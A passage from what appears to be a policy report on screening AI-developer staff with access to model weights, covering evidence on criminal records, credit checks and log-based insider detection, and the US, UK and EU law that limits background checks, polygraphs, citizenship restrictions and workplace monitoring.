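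This does not show that felony records are harmless in general, because the military presumably turned away many of the worst risks. Recruiters examined each applicant's offense, age at the time, references and qualifications before granting a waiver, and a senior officer had to approve the serious cases. Earlier Defense Department studies also had mixed results. Lundquist and colleagues cite one that found no difference in disciplinary problems in the Navy, and another in which Marines with felony waivers were 17% more likely to leave as unsuitable. The military results do support looking at the whole case instead of rejecting everyone with a record.

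Credit checks have less evidence supporting them. Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, examined how credit scores relate to personality and behavior at work. They found no correlation between poor credit and theft or other deviant behavior, according to a university release, *Researchers find link between personality and credit scores* (2011). Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer also found no relationship between credit history and either performance ratings or citations for misconduct, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*.

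These studies may have been too small to find a weak effect. A study by the same two researchers sampled 178 employees in financial services and collections jobs, 70 of whom no longer worked for the employer, according to *Discrediting Workers*, a report by the advocacy group Demos. A sample that size could easily miss a correlation of 0.15, about what Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for integrity tests. Still, these studies are the closest substitute for the comparison group that the spy database lacks, and they give employers no good reason to think that indebted staff are more dishonest than other staff.

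Past conduct on the job seems to be more informative. In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) found that police misconduct is partly predictable, and that even a simple count of past complaints helps decide which officers need early intervention. They used more than ten years of Chicago Police Department records (University of Chicago Crime Lab, 2024). According to the South Seattle Emerald (2024), a machine-learning model predicted better than the count only in workforces above about 500 officers, and was only about two percentage points ahead at 1,000. A developer with 200 people who can access its weights would probably gain nothing by training its own model, and it would have almost no past espionage cases to train it on.

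### Predicting insiders from computer logs

Much of the recent technical work looks for insiders in records of logins, file access, email and web use. The Google and Twitter cases suggest that these records are a promising place to look, but the 2025 and 2026 studies described here all used simulated data. Real logs with confirmed insiders are scarce, partly because they are expensive to collect and label, as *Chimera* (2025) explains. *Chimera* instead uses AI agents to simulate a company's employees, including an insider.

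The usual source of data is the CERT dataset, which describes a fictional organization. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists its weaknesses, including little variety in behavior and a lack of the chat threads, work tickets and code-change requests common in a modern company's systems. The paper offers a replacement dataset, which is also synthetic.

The dataset also has far too many malicious users. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) reports that one version has 70 malicious users to about 1,000 normal ones, and another has 99 to 2,000. If the check at the start of this section were used on 70 recruits and 1,000 honest people, about 41% of its flags would be right instead of 2%, with no improvement in the check itself.

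Beadles and Cain trained a model on normal activity and had it score periods that looked unusual. It detected short attacks mainly by the unusual timing of activity, while for longer attacks the amount of activity also helped. They tuned the scoring on the same data they used to test it, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They accept that synthetic results do not directly predict performance in a real company, and say they wanted to understand the signals, not achieve record performance.

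*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes the CERT data less carefully, as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Its method reduced false positives from 79.72 to 6.32 a day. Over 250 working days, that is still about 1,600 false positives a year in an organization of roughly 1,000 people. Another method in the same comparison produced 0.42 a day but caught almost no insiders. The polygraph committee described this trade-off between false positives and missed insiders in 2003.

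Language models have had similar trouble. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 381 ordinary log entries and 4 from an insider, all of them synthetic. Both models found all 4, but only about 9% of Sonnet's flags and 2% of GPT-4o's were correct, even though roughly 1 entry in 100 was malicious, a much higher share than a real company would see. Newer models may well raise fewer false alarms, but four synthetic entries can't show how they would do against a patient insider who copies files only during normal work.

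### From ordinary misconduct to espionage

The studies of real workers measure theft, complaints, dismissal and poor performance. These outcomes are common enough to study, but that also makes them poor substitutes for state recruitment. A call center that dismisses 4.5% of its staff for misconduct has a misconduct rate more than 20 times the imaginary developer's rate of recruited insiders.

Recruited insiders may also differ from careless or dishonest employees, who often leave a trail of complaints and bad reviews. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to prefer someone whom managers trust with important work. A test that picks out poor performers would not have flagged Ana Montes. A recruited insider may also have professional help in preparing for a check, unlike a salesperson who steals from the till.

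The studies also include only people an employer had already hired, so the worst applicants are probably missing. A weak result among employees therefore does not prove that a check is useless at hiring, but it does count against rescreening, which covers people who have already passed once.

Direct evidence of misuse should transfer better. If almost no honest engineer copies weights outside an approved system, an alert for doing so could have a false-alarm rate near 0.1%, and in the example about half of such alerts would be right. This is a reasonable hope, but confirming it would require measuring the rate in real access records. The government could supply similar rates for other kinds of alert if it published how many of its continuous-vetting alerts prove valid.

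### Deterrence and the recruiter's costs

This arithmetic counts only the people a check flags. It leaves out people who never apply for a job, or who refuse a foreign offer, because they expect the employer to find out. A check that is poor at detection could still be worthwhile if it deterred enough people.

Screening could also make recruitment harder, an effect NIST calls "Exert". If a foreign service wants to place someone inside a developer and half of its willing candidates would fail the check, it needs two candidates on average instead of one. If one approach in five ends with a report to the FBI, two approaches have a 36% chance of producing at least one.

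This argument is much stronger for planted insiders than for recruited ones. An intelligence service that recruits current employees can choose from people who have already passed screening at hiring. Rescreening makes recruitment harder only if being recruited leaves detectable signs, or if employees believe it does.

The evidence that polygraph screening deters violations is thin. The National Research Council judged from field reports and indirect scientific evidence that screening probably has some value in deterring violations, prompting admissions and discouraging poor security risks from applying. It attributed these benefits to people's belief in the test, regardless of its accuracy. A foreign intelligence service can weaken these benefits by reading the research and telling its recruit that the test is easier to pass than it looks. The council also warned that too much confidence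 in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions and drive away skilled staff.

A check can also push someone toward espionage, as it did Thomas Cavanagh. Nobody knows how many people an upcoming check has deterred, because those who decide not to spy do not appear in any database.

An experiment could in principle show whether rescreening reduces recruitment, but it would have to be very large. If rescreening halved recruitment from 2 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 employees with rescreening and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to discover every recruit in both groups.

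## What US law allows a private employer to do

No single US statute governs how a private employer screens its staff, but rules on background reports, discrimination, privacy and retaliation each cover part of it. Their allowances for national security mostly help government agencies and firms carrying out a government requirement. An AI developer that adopts SP 800-172 voluntarily does not fall into either group.

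Anna, a hypothetical engineer, is a Russian citizen with a green card, which makes her a lawful permanent resident of the United States. She applies to an AI developer in San Francisco for a job with access to model weights.

### The background report

The developer's own staff can interview Anna, call her former employers and confirm her degree with few federal formalities. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when the developer buys a report on her from a consumer reporting agency, such as a background-check company. The act covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life as well as credit, so it also covers a purchased criminal-records search.

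The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* sets out the main steps:

1. The developer tells Anna in writing that it may obtain a report, in a document that contains only this disclosure.
2. Anna gives written permission, which may be on the same document.
3. The developer certifies to the agency that it has followed these steps and will not use the report to break equal-opportunity laws.
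4. If the developer intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it first gives her a copy and a written description of her rights.

After a rejection, the developer must also tell her which agency supplied the report and how to dispute it.

Employers often get the first step wrong. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that an employer had willfully violated the act by adding a liability waiver to the disclosure. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), it held that an employer could not add even disclosures required by state laws. An employer that willfully violates the act can owe each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of any loss, so the total in a class action can be large.

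The fourth step protects an applicant whose report contains somebody else's conviction. It is much less suitable for a counterespionage inquiry, because it shows the suspect what the employer has found. Congress made an exception only for federal agencies. When an inquiry concerns a person's access to classified information, or whether such information has been lost or compromised, the head of an agency can delay providing the copy by finding in writing that it would, for example, lead to flight from prosecution or the destruction of evidence. Private employers, including AI developers, have no equivalent power.

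### Repeating the check

Anna gets the job, and the developer wants to check her record again every two years. Under federal law, one consent can probably cover these checks. Federal Trade Commission staff wrote in a 2011 summary of the FCRA that it can, if the original disclosure makes clear that the employer may obtain reports throughout employment. The statute requires the disclosure at some point before the employer obtains a report, and sets no expiry date for the employee's permission.

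California is stricter. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers most purchased reports on a person's character, including criminal-records searches. Employers' lawyers generally read it as requiring a new disclosure and signature for each report, so Anna would probably have to sign again in her second year. The disclosure must name the agency and describe the investigation, and Anna can ask for a copy of the result. If she sues individually over a violation, she can recover $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater.

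These rules make it hard for a California employer to copy the government's continuous vetting by buying a service that reports new arrests as they happen. The developer would need new consent for each report but could not know in advance when one would arrive. The developer could avoid the agency rules by searching public records itself, but it would generally have to give Anna what it found within seven days.

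The rules are looser once the developer suspects something specific. For example, a colleague might report that Anna has an undeclared consultancy for a foreign company, and the developer might hire an outside investigator. The FCRA's ordinary disclosure and consent rules do not apply to the investigator's report if it concerns suspected misconduct at work, or a breach of the law or of an existing written company policy. The developer can share the report with essentially no one but its agents and certain authorities, and it cannot use this exemption to investigate Anna's creditworthiness. If it then acts against her, it must give her a summary of the findings but need not name its sources. California also lifts its disclosure and consent rules when an employer suspects wrongdoing.

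A written duty to declare outside work and foreign income is therefore useful even if a recruited insider ignores it, because a suspected breach gives the developer something specific to investigate under the exemption, which a general wish to know whether Anna is still trustworthy does not.

The source of the information also affects how quickly the developer can respond. Under the FCRA, an adverse action includes any employment decision that adversely affects a current employee. Removing Anna's access to the weights because of a routine purchased report could well qualify, and if it does, she must get a copy of the report before the developer removes her access. If the developer acts on its own logs or on what a colleague reported, the FCRA does not apply, and the developer can restrict her access the same afternoon.

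### Criminal records and debts

California's Fair Chance Act bars employers with five or more workers from asking about convictions before they make a conditional offer. If an AI developer then finds that an applicant has a conviction, it must consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. Before withdrawing the offer, the developer must tell the applicant which conviction it is concerned about, provide any report it used, and allow at least five business days for a reply. The applicant gets five more business days if they dispute the record and are gathering evidence. The act exempts jobs for which the law requires a criminal-records check, but following a voluntary standard does not qualify a job for this exemption.

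State regulations extend these protections to existing employees when a new policy leads the employer to review their criminal history. A developer that starts rescreening its staff should therefore expect to give current engineers the same notices and time to reply as it gives applicants.

California generally prohibits employers from asking about or using an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, but they may ask about an arrest if the person is out on bail awaiting trial. The invented policy given earlier counted any arrest for theft or fraud as adverse information, so the developer would need to rewrite it for California staff. The developer could still investigate the conduct behind an arrest if it had other evidence, such as an invoice or an access log.

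Federal discrimination law also limits the use of criminal records. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also bars rules that look neutral but exclude one group more often, known as disparate impact, unless the employer can show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. A ban on employing anyone with a record can fail this test because conviction rates differ by race. In 2012, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued guidance recommending that employers consider the offense, how much time has passed and the job, much as California requires.

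Federal enforcement of this rule fell sharply in 2025. In an April executive order, the president told agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The EEOC said in September that it would close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. These steps greatly reduced the risk of a federal investigation, but Title VII's disparate-impact provision remains law. A rejected applicant can still sue under it, and California enforces its own version.

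Title VII has a national security exception that protects an employer that rejects someone for failing to meet a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order. A denied clearance would normally count, but a developer's own screening policy would not.

California also lets employers use credit reports only for listed kinds of jobs. One category is jobs with access to trade secrets that the employer takes reasonable steps to protect, which probably covers engineers who work with unreleased model weights. The developer would have to tell Anna which category it was relying on. The weak evidence on credit checks is probably a better reason to leave them out than the law is.

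Federal law limits how a developer can use what it learns about an employee's debts. Bankruptcy law bars private employers from dismissing someone solely because they have been bankrupt, though several appeals courts have held that it does not protect job applicants. Another federal statute prohibits dismissing an employee because a creditor has taken part of their wages to recover a single debt. A developer may ask an employee how they suddenly paid off a large loan, but it should not dismiss them for having taken out the loan.

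### Medical questions and lie detectors

The clearance system considers psychological conditions, but a private employer rarely can. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the developer may not ask Anna medical questions before offering her a job. After an offer, it may require a medical examination, but only if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. Once she starts work, any medical question must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. This usually requires evidence specific to her, such as behavior suggesting that she cannot do the job safely.

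A personality test can count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that an employer broke the law by screening candidates for promotion with a test designed partly to diagnose mental illness. An integrity test that only asks about honesty and attitudes toward rules is less likely to count as a medical examination.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act also restricts questions about family medical history, which it treats as genetic information. An interviewer could violate it by asking Anna whether her parents have ever had a serious mental illness. The developer should instead ask about the security risk, such as whether anyone has pressured her to disclose company information.

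The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. The Act also covers voice-stress analyzers and similar devices, but not written honesty questionnaires. Federal agencies may test their own staff. For counterintelligence purposes, some agencies may also test employees of certain defense and intelligence contractors, but this does not give the contractors a general power to test.

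A developer could use the exception for ongoing investigations into an economic loss, which expressly covers theft and industrial espionage. If a copy of the weights turned up on an outside server, the developer could ask an employee to take a polygraph test only if the employee had access to the weights and the developer reasonably suspected them of involvement. Access alone would not be enough, so the developer could not test everyone who could have made the copy.

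The developer would have to give Anna a written explanation of the incident and its grounds for suspecting her at least 48 hours before the polygraph test. She could refuse or stop at any time, and the developer could not dismiss her for the result or for refusing without other supporting evidence. California separately prohibits private employers from demanding a polygraph as a condition of employment. A developer would usually do better to spend the time reviewing its logs, given these conditions and the test's limited accuracy.

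### Whether the developer may hire only citizens

Section 1324b of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, prohibits employers with more than three workers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and most lawful permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible, so the developer's legal position may depend on a date in Anna's immigration file that it has no legitimate reason to ask about.

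This section does not protect people on temporary work visas from citizenship discrimination, but they do have protection from national-origin discrimination. The Department of Justice's *IER's Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the latter as including unequal treatment over birthplace, ancestry or accent. The department handles national-origin claims against employers with 4 to 14 workers, and the EEOC handles them against larger ones.

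Section 1324b allows an employer to restrict a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General determines that the restriction is essential for the employer to do business with a government agency. An employer may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but this does not allow the developer to turn Anna away when she is the better candidate.

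A developer that voluntarily adopts SP 800-172 almost certainly cannot use the exception for required restrictions. The standard is a guideline that Ross and colleagues say nongovernmental organizations may use "on a voluntary basis". It is not a regulation or an executive order, and no agency has put it into a contract with the developer. The draft requirement to verify citizenship leaves the content of the rule blank, so a developer that fills in "US citizens" has chosen that restriction itself.

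The Justice Department's letters to employers support this reading. In the main letter, the Department of Justice (2010) answered a lawyer for a company that made castings for a defense contractor. The contractor wanted only US citizens to inspect the castings, but the company had never seen the government contract that supposedly required this. The department replied that an employer must show that it has to discriminate for the specific position, and suggested asking the contractor's contracting officer. A private customer's demand for citizens would not, by itself, justify an AI developer in restricting a position to them either.

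The department attached two older letters, from 2000 and 2002, that are even more relevant to SP 800-172. They say that if a contract allows noncitizens access but requires a more thorough background review for them, the employer may not limit the job to citizens. Enhanced screening under requirement 3.9.1e is that kind of review. The letters also reject blanket policies, because a restriction on a few jobs does not cover cafeteria workers or technical staff on other contracts.

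Even a contract containing the citizenship requirement might not be enough for the exception to apply. If the agency left the blank for the developer to fill, the developer could have chosen a wider group, such as citizens and permanent residents, so it would struggle to show that the contract required it to exclude Anna. If the agency wrote "US citizens" and identified the positions, the exception would very likely apply. The Department of Justice (2012) recommends telling applicants in the job posting that a government contract requires citizenship for the specific position, which a developer without such a contract could not truthfully say.

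These letters are general guidance and do not bind a court, but they use the ordinary meaning of "required". A developer that guessed wrong could be ordered to hire the rejected applicant, pay lost wages and pay a civil penalty. The statute sets the penalty at $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order, before adjustment for inflation.

The developer might instead hire Anna and keep her away from the weights. Section 1324b's citizenship rule covers hiring, recruitment for a fee and dismissal, but not assignments within the company. However, 42 U.S.C. 1981 guarantees everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. The Ninth Circuit reads it as covering discrimination based on citizenship, and in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024) it allowed a US citizen to sue over an alleged preference for visa holders. Anna could bring a similar claim over a rule that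 keeps noncitizens away from the weights.

Targeting Russians or people with relatives in Russia would be even riskier, because an employer cannot defend deliberate national-origin discrimination just by showing a business need. The developer can act on what Anna has done, such as hiding foreign income, but it should not treat her birthplace as adverse information.

### Sharing controlled technology with foreign staff

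Export-control law sometimes requires a company to treat foreign employees differently, which is probably why so many employers think it allows citizens-only hiring. The two main sets of rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many civilian technologies with possible military uses. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, releasing controlled data to someone who is not a "US person" counts as an export, known as a deemed export, even if both people are in the United States.

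The Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) lists US citizens, US nationals, lawful permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum as US persons. Anna is a Russian citizen, but her green card makes her a lawful permanent resident, so the developer can share controlled technology with her in the United States without an export license. If she had a temporary work visa instead, showing her the same technology could count as an export to Russia and require a license.

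The developer must first find out whether its technology is controlled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The developer's other technology, such as designs for advanced chips, may still need a license. Information the developer lawfully publishes is generally outside the EAR.

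According to the Justice Department's guidance, ITAR and the EAR contain no hiring requirements, so neither gives an employer a reason to limit jobs to citizens. An employer may ask whether an applicant is a US person when the position involves controlled items. The 2002 letter recommends a single yes-or-no question covering all the permitted groups, because the employer doesn't need to know which group the applicant belongs to. Greenberg Traurig's *Immigrant and Employee Rights at the Department of Justice* advises companies to recruit "US persons" instead of citizens for export-controlled work.

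The employer should also keep this question separate from Form I-9, which every new employee completes to show permission to work. Employees choose which of the acceptable documents to present for that form. If an employer demands proof of citizenship during the same process, it restricts that choice. The Justice Department therefore recommends separate procedures and files.

General Motors required permanent residents to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment until at least 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023). The Department of Justice found that an American CyberSystems advertisement for work involving ITAR and EAR materials had invited only citizens and permanent residents to apply. That excluded refugees and people granted asylum, who have the same access rights under the regulations. A San Francisco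 company stopped making the same mistake after a Department of Justice investigation that found no harmed workers and not enough evidence of a violation.

The best-known case ended without a decision on whether the employer had discriminated or had misread the export rules. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged and rejected refugees and people granted asylum, and had wrongly claimed that export laws prevented it from hiring them. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025), SpaceX persuaded a court that the use of administrative judges was probably unconstitutional, and the resulting injunction froze the case for over a year. The department then asked to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent it from filing the same case again, according to JURIST's *US DOJ seeks to drop lawsuit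 accusing SpaceX of immigrant discrimination* (2025).

The Department of Justice has since focused more on employers that favor foreign workers over Americans. In February 2026 it announced the eighth settlement since it relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, with a company whose AI-generated advertisement sought only people on certain visas. In April the staffing company Compunnel agreed to pay $255,420 in penalties and $58,000 to a US citizen it had rejected, according to the department.

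It still pursues the older kind of case, however. The Department of Justice's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* lists a utility and an IT services company that agreed in February to stop restricting jobs by citizenship without proper justification. In March, a manufacturing and distribution company agreed to correct its incomplete description of who counts as a US person. Citizens-only rules can harm citizens when the people applying them misunderstand who qualifies. In another case on the list, a naturalized citizen lost a job offer after showing a staffing company her naturalization certificate. She received $5,600 in back pay.

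### Monitoring Anna at work and outside it

An AI developer can generally log who opens, copies or moves its model weights. Federal wiretapping and stored-communications laws give companies considerable freedom to monitor their own systems, particularly when employees have consented, but do not allow them to break into anyone's personal account. If an employee uploads a file to her own cloud storage, the developer can examine the upload in its network logs, but it should not access her account without her consent or a court order.

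California's constitution also protects privacy against private employers, so the developer should limit monitoring to what it needs. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office to catch whoever was viewing pornography there at night. The state's Supreme Court held that the home had intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the office, but not seriously enough for them to win, because it had a legitimate reason for using the camera and had limited its location and hours. Reviewing 90 days of Anna's access to weights after a specific report would be easier to defend than recording everything she types for a year.

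Recording her conversations is much riskier, since California normally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent.

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees' data since January 2023. A company large enough to be covered must tell staff what data it collects and why, and must collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions that include some security uses. In January 2027, state regulations will add duties for employers that use automated tools to make decisions such as dismissal with little human involvement. A developer that uses software to score its engineers for espionage risk should therefore have a person make the decision. The false-alarm figures are another reason to do so.

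The developer's staff may read Anna's public posts, but California prohibits the developer from demanding her social media passwords or requiring her to open an account in front of a manager. The developer may request specific material that it reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Public posts can also reveal religion, health and politics, so the developer would be wise to have someone not involved in the hiring decision remove those details.

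California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so joining a protest calling for a pause in AI development is not adverse information. The state also generally protects cannabis use outside work, except in jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. An undeclared job with a competitor can count as adverse information, because employers can generally prohibit competing work during employment.

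Federal labor law also protects most nonsupervisory employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. In *Stericycle* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as discouraging such activity. The employer can rebut this by showing that a narrower rule would not serve its legitimate purpose. The Board tends to change this test when its majority changes, but a narrow rule is safer under any version. For example, a duty to report unauthorized copying of weights is safer than a duty to report "disloyal conversations", which could cover engineers complaining about their pay.

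### Acting on a report

When the colleague reports Anna's consultancy, the developer can suspend her access immediately, without first proving espionage, because it employs her at will. It should be able to show that it would have treated another engineer the same way, and that it did not act because of her nationality or a protected complaint. Keeping her on full pay reduces the harm if the report is wrong.

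Careless statements about an employee could lead to a defamation claim. If a security manager tells the whole team that Anna is a Russian spy and she is not, she may have a strong case. California gives qualified protection to statements made without malice to people with a shared interest in the matter, which would normally cover a factual report to human resources and the engineers who control access. The manager could tell them, "Anna did not declare this contract, and we are reviewing her logs," which is accurate and gives them all the information they need to act.

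California also protects reports to the FBI or police unless the person making them knows they are false or recklessly disregards whether they are true. Warning other AI companies not to hire a former employee would be much riskier. California makes it an offense to use misrepresentation to prevent a former employee from getting another job, and the employee could claim three times their losses.

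Anna may see some of what the developer has written about her. California employees have a right to inspect personnel records about their performance or any grievance concerning them, though not records of an investigation into a possible crime. The developer should separate confirmed facts from allegations in the file, and record when it clears someone.

### When the suspect is also a whistleblower

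Suppose Anna copies internal safety-test results and sends them to a government agency because she believes the developer is hiding a serious danger. The access logs may look much like those from the first stage of a theft. A security team could mistake her for a recruited insider, and a manager could use the adverse-information process to punish her for reporting.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some AI staff who report dangers or violations. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of models trained with the most computing power. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific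 and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover every engineer with access to model weights. An engineer who works on storage systems and has no responsibility for safety risks may have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. That statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, so it might not cover reports of dangerous but lawful conduct.

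Under both statutes, once Anna shows that her report contributed to the developer's action against her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. California's general rules also presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activities, though the employer can rebut this. It would help the developer if a log alert came before her report and led to the same response that other employees received. Its case would be weaker if it began searching for her old mistakes the day after she reported.

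The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives Anna immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in new confidentiality agreements if they want to claim certain extra damages from the employee. The access agreements in the NIST draft would be a natural place for this notice.

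The immunity covers disclosure, but it is less clear how far it protects the copying beforehand. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a bank sued an internal auditor who had taken confidential records and reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators. A federal judge in San Diego refused to rule out his whistleblower defenses and considered it important whether what he had taken was reasonable. Anna would be in a much stronger position if she copied only the relevant test results than if she also took the model weights.

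The developer can restrict access to the weights while it investigates, even when the employee says she is a whistleblower. But it should give the decision to someone who is not the subject of her complaint, and leave her a way to send evidence to the authorities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". This requirement gives them a good reason to control copying, but it does not require enhanced background checks or a citizens-only rule.

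### Which measures a developer can use

The table assumes a California developer with no government contract, except where it mentions one.

| Measure | Position | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity, degrees and past jobs | Generally lawful | Treat everyone in the same job alike |
| Require declarations of outside work and foreign income | Generally lawful | Keep the duty specific and exclude protected activity |
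| Log access to model weights | Generally lawful | Tell staff, and stay on company systems |
| Restrict access during an inquiry | Generally lawful | No discriminatory or retaliatory reason; if a purchased report prompted it, an advance copy may be necessary |
| Report suspected espionage to the FBI | Generally lawful | Report facts honestly |
| Buy a criminal-records report at hiring | Lawful with conditions | Conditional offer first, then disclosure, consent, individual assessment and time to reply |
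| Repeat that report during employment | Lawful with conditions | One consent may be enough federally, but probably not in California |
| Buy a credit report | Lawful with conditions | The job must fit a California exception, such as access to trade secrets |
| Hire an investigator to examine suspected misconduct | Lawful with conditions | Limited circulation, and a summary after adverse action |
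| Ask whether someone is a US person | Lawful with conditions | Only for jobs with controlled items, and separately from Form I-9 |
| Limit a job to citizens under a government contract | Lawful with conditions | The contract must require it for that position |
| Request a polygraph after a specific theft | Lawful with conditions | Access, reasonable suspicion, written notice and the right to refuse |
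| Use polygraphs for routine screening | Usually barred | The federal polygraph act |
| Hire only citizens under a voluntary standard | Usually barred | No law or government contract requires it |
| Exclude people because of birthplace or relatives abroad | Usually barred | National-origin discrimination |
| Give existing staff routine psychiatric examinations | Usually barred | Federal disability law requires a job-related need |
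| Ask for family medical history | Usually barred | Federal genetic-information law |
| Demand personal social media passwords | Usually barred | California labor law |

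## What UK and EU law allows

Large AI developers also employ researchers in London, Paris, Zurich and elsewhere, some of whom can access the same systems as their colleagues in San Francisco. A developer that applies one screening policy to all of them will probably break the law in at least one office. Employment and data protection law generally depend on where the employee works, even if the weights are kept on American servers. Zurich is under Swiss law rather than UK or EU law, and Swiss employers may use only data that concerns a person's suitability for the job or that they need to carry out the employment contract.

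The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal justification for every use of personal data, including keeping a colleague's report on file. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU, so its basic rules are still much the same.

### Why a signed consent form is not enough

Under the GDPR, an employer must have at least one of the listed lawful bases before it uses someone's data. Consent is one of them, but it counts only if the person gives it freely, and an engineer who fears losing a job can hardly refuse. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore advises in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that consent is usually inappropriate at work. A consent form that satisfies US law for a purchased background report may not provide a lawful basis in Europe.

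The most useful legal basis for a private employer is usually "legitimate interests". The employer must have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and check that the employee's interests do not outweigh its own. Preventing the theft of model weights is plainly a legitimate purpose, and logging who copies them is only mildly intrusive. Reading all of the engineers' messages would be much harder to defend, because the logs would reveal copying with less intrusion. The employer would also collect messages to doctors and union representatives, and it needs a further justification to process data on health or union membership.

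An employer must write a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to put employees' rights at high risk. The assessment sets out the risks and how the employer will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before the monitoring starts. The ICO gives keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing. Software that scores engineers for espionage risk would almost certainly need an assessment.

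### Criminal records in the EU

Article 10 of the GDPR allows the use of data on criminal convictions and offenses only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. A private employer therefore needs a law that permits the check, even if it has a good business reason for running one.

The Spanish data protection authority applied this rule to Amazon Road Transport Spain in February 2022. The company required freelance truck drivers to provide certificates showing that they had no criminal record, and a trade union complained, according to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The company argued that Article 10 did not cover these certificates. The authority held that it covers certificates even when they show no criminal record, according to *Spain*, by the law firm BDK Advokati. Otherwise an employer could select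 applicants by whether they had a clean certificate and claim that it had never handled criminal-record data.

Consent did not help the company either, because an employee's consent cannot lift the restriction in Article 10, according to Hogan Lovells' *Criminal background checks in Spain*. The authority fined the company €2 million for demanding the certificates and ordered it to stop requiring them and delete those it held. Applicants had also agreed to let a US screening firm and other Amazon companies receive their data, according to the blog datenschutz notizen. The authority found no breach of the rules on international transfers, according to DataGuidance.

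The Spanish case involved truck drivers, not engineers with access to model weights, and Spain has a national provision that reinforces Article 10. Other member states may permit more. German employers, for example, can generally ask about convictions that are relevant to the job. But the Spanish authority has continued to enforce the rules on criminal record certificates. In May 2025 it fined another company €100,000 for requesting them before inviting applicants to interview, which broke the rule against collecting more data than necessary. According to the law firm Garrigues (2026), a later Spanish judgment confirms that this rule applies as soon as an employer asks for the data, even if the person never provides it.

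Continuous checks are harder to justify than a single check at hiring. The employer needs legal authority for every search and must explain why it needs the data when nothing has raised a question about the employee. The weak link between criminal records and misconduct at work makes that harder to explain. A US-style feed of court records may also be unavailable. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court may not disclose a person's convictions to a requester who hasn't shown a specific interest in obtaining them.

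The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) nevertheless encourages AI developers to screen their staff. The measures against insider threats in its safety and security chapter include background checks on employees and contractors with access to model parameters, according to the security association ASIS International. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is therefore probably not the kind of law that Article 10 requires, but it could still help a developer justify checks on identity, degrees and past jobs, which Article 10 does not restrict.

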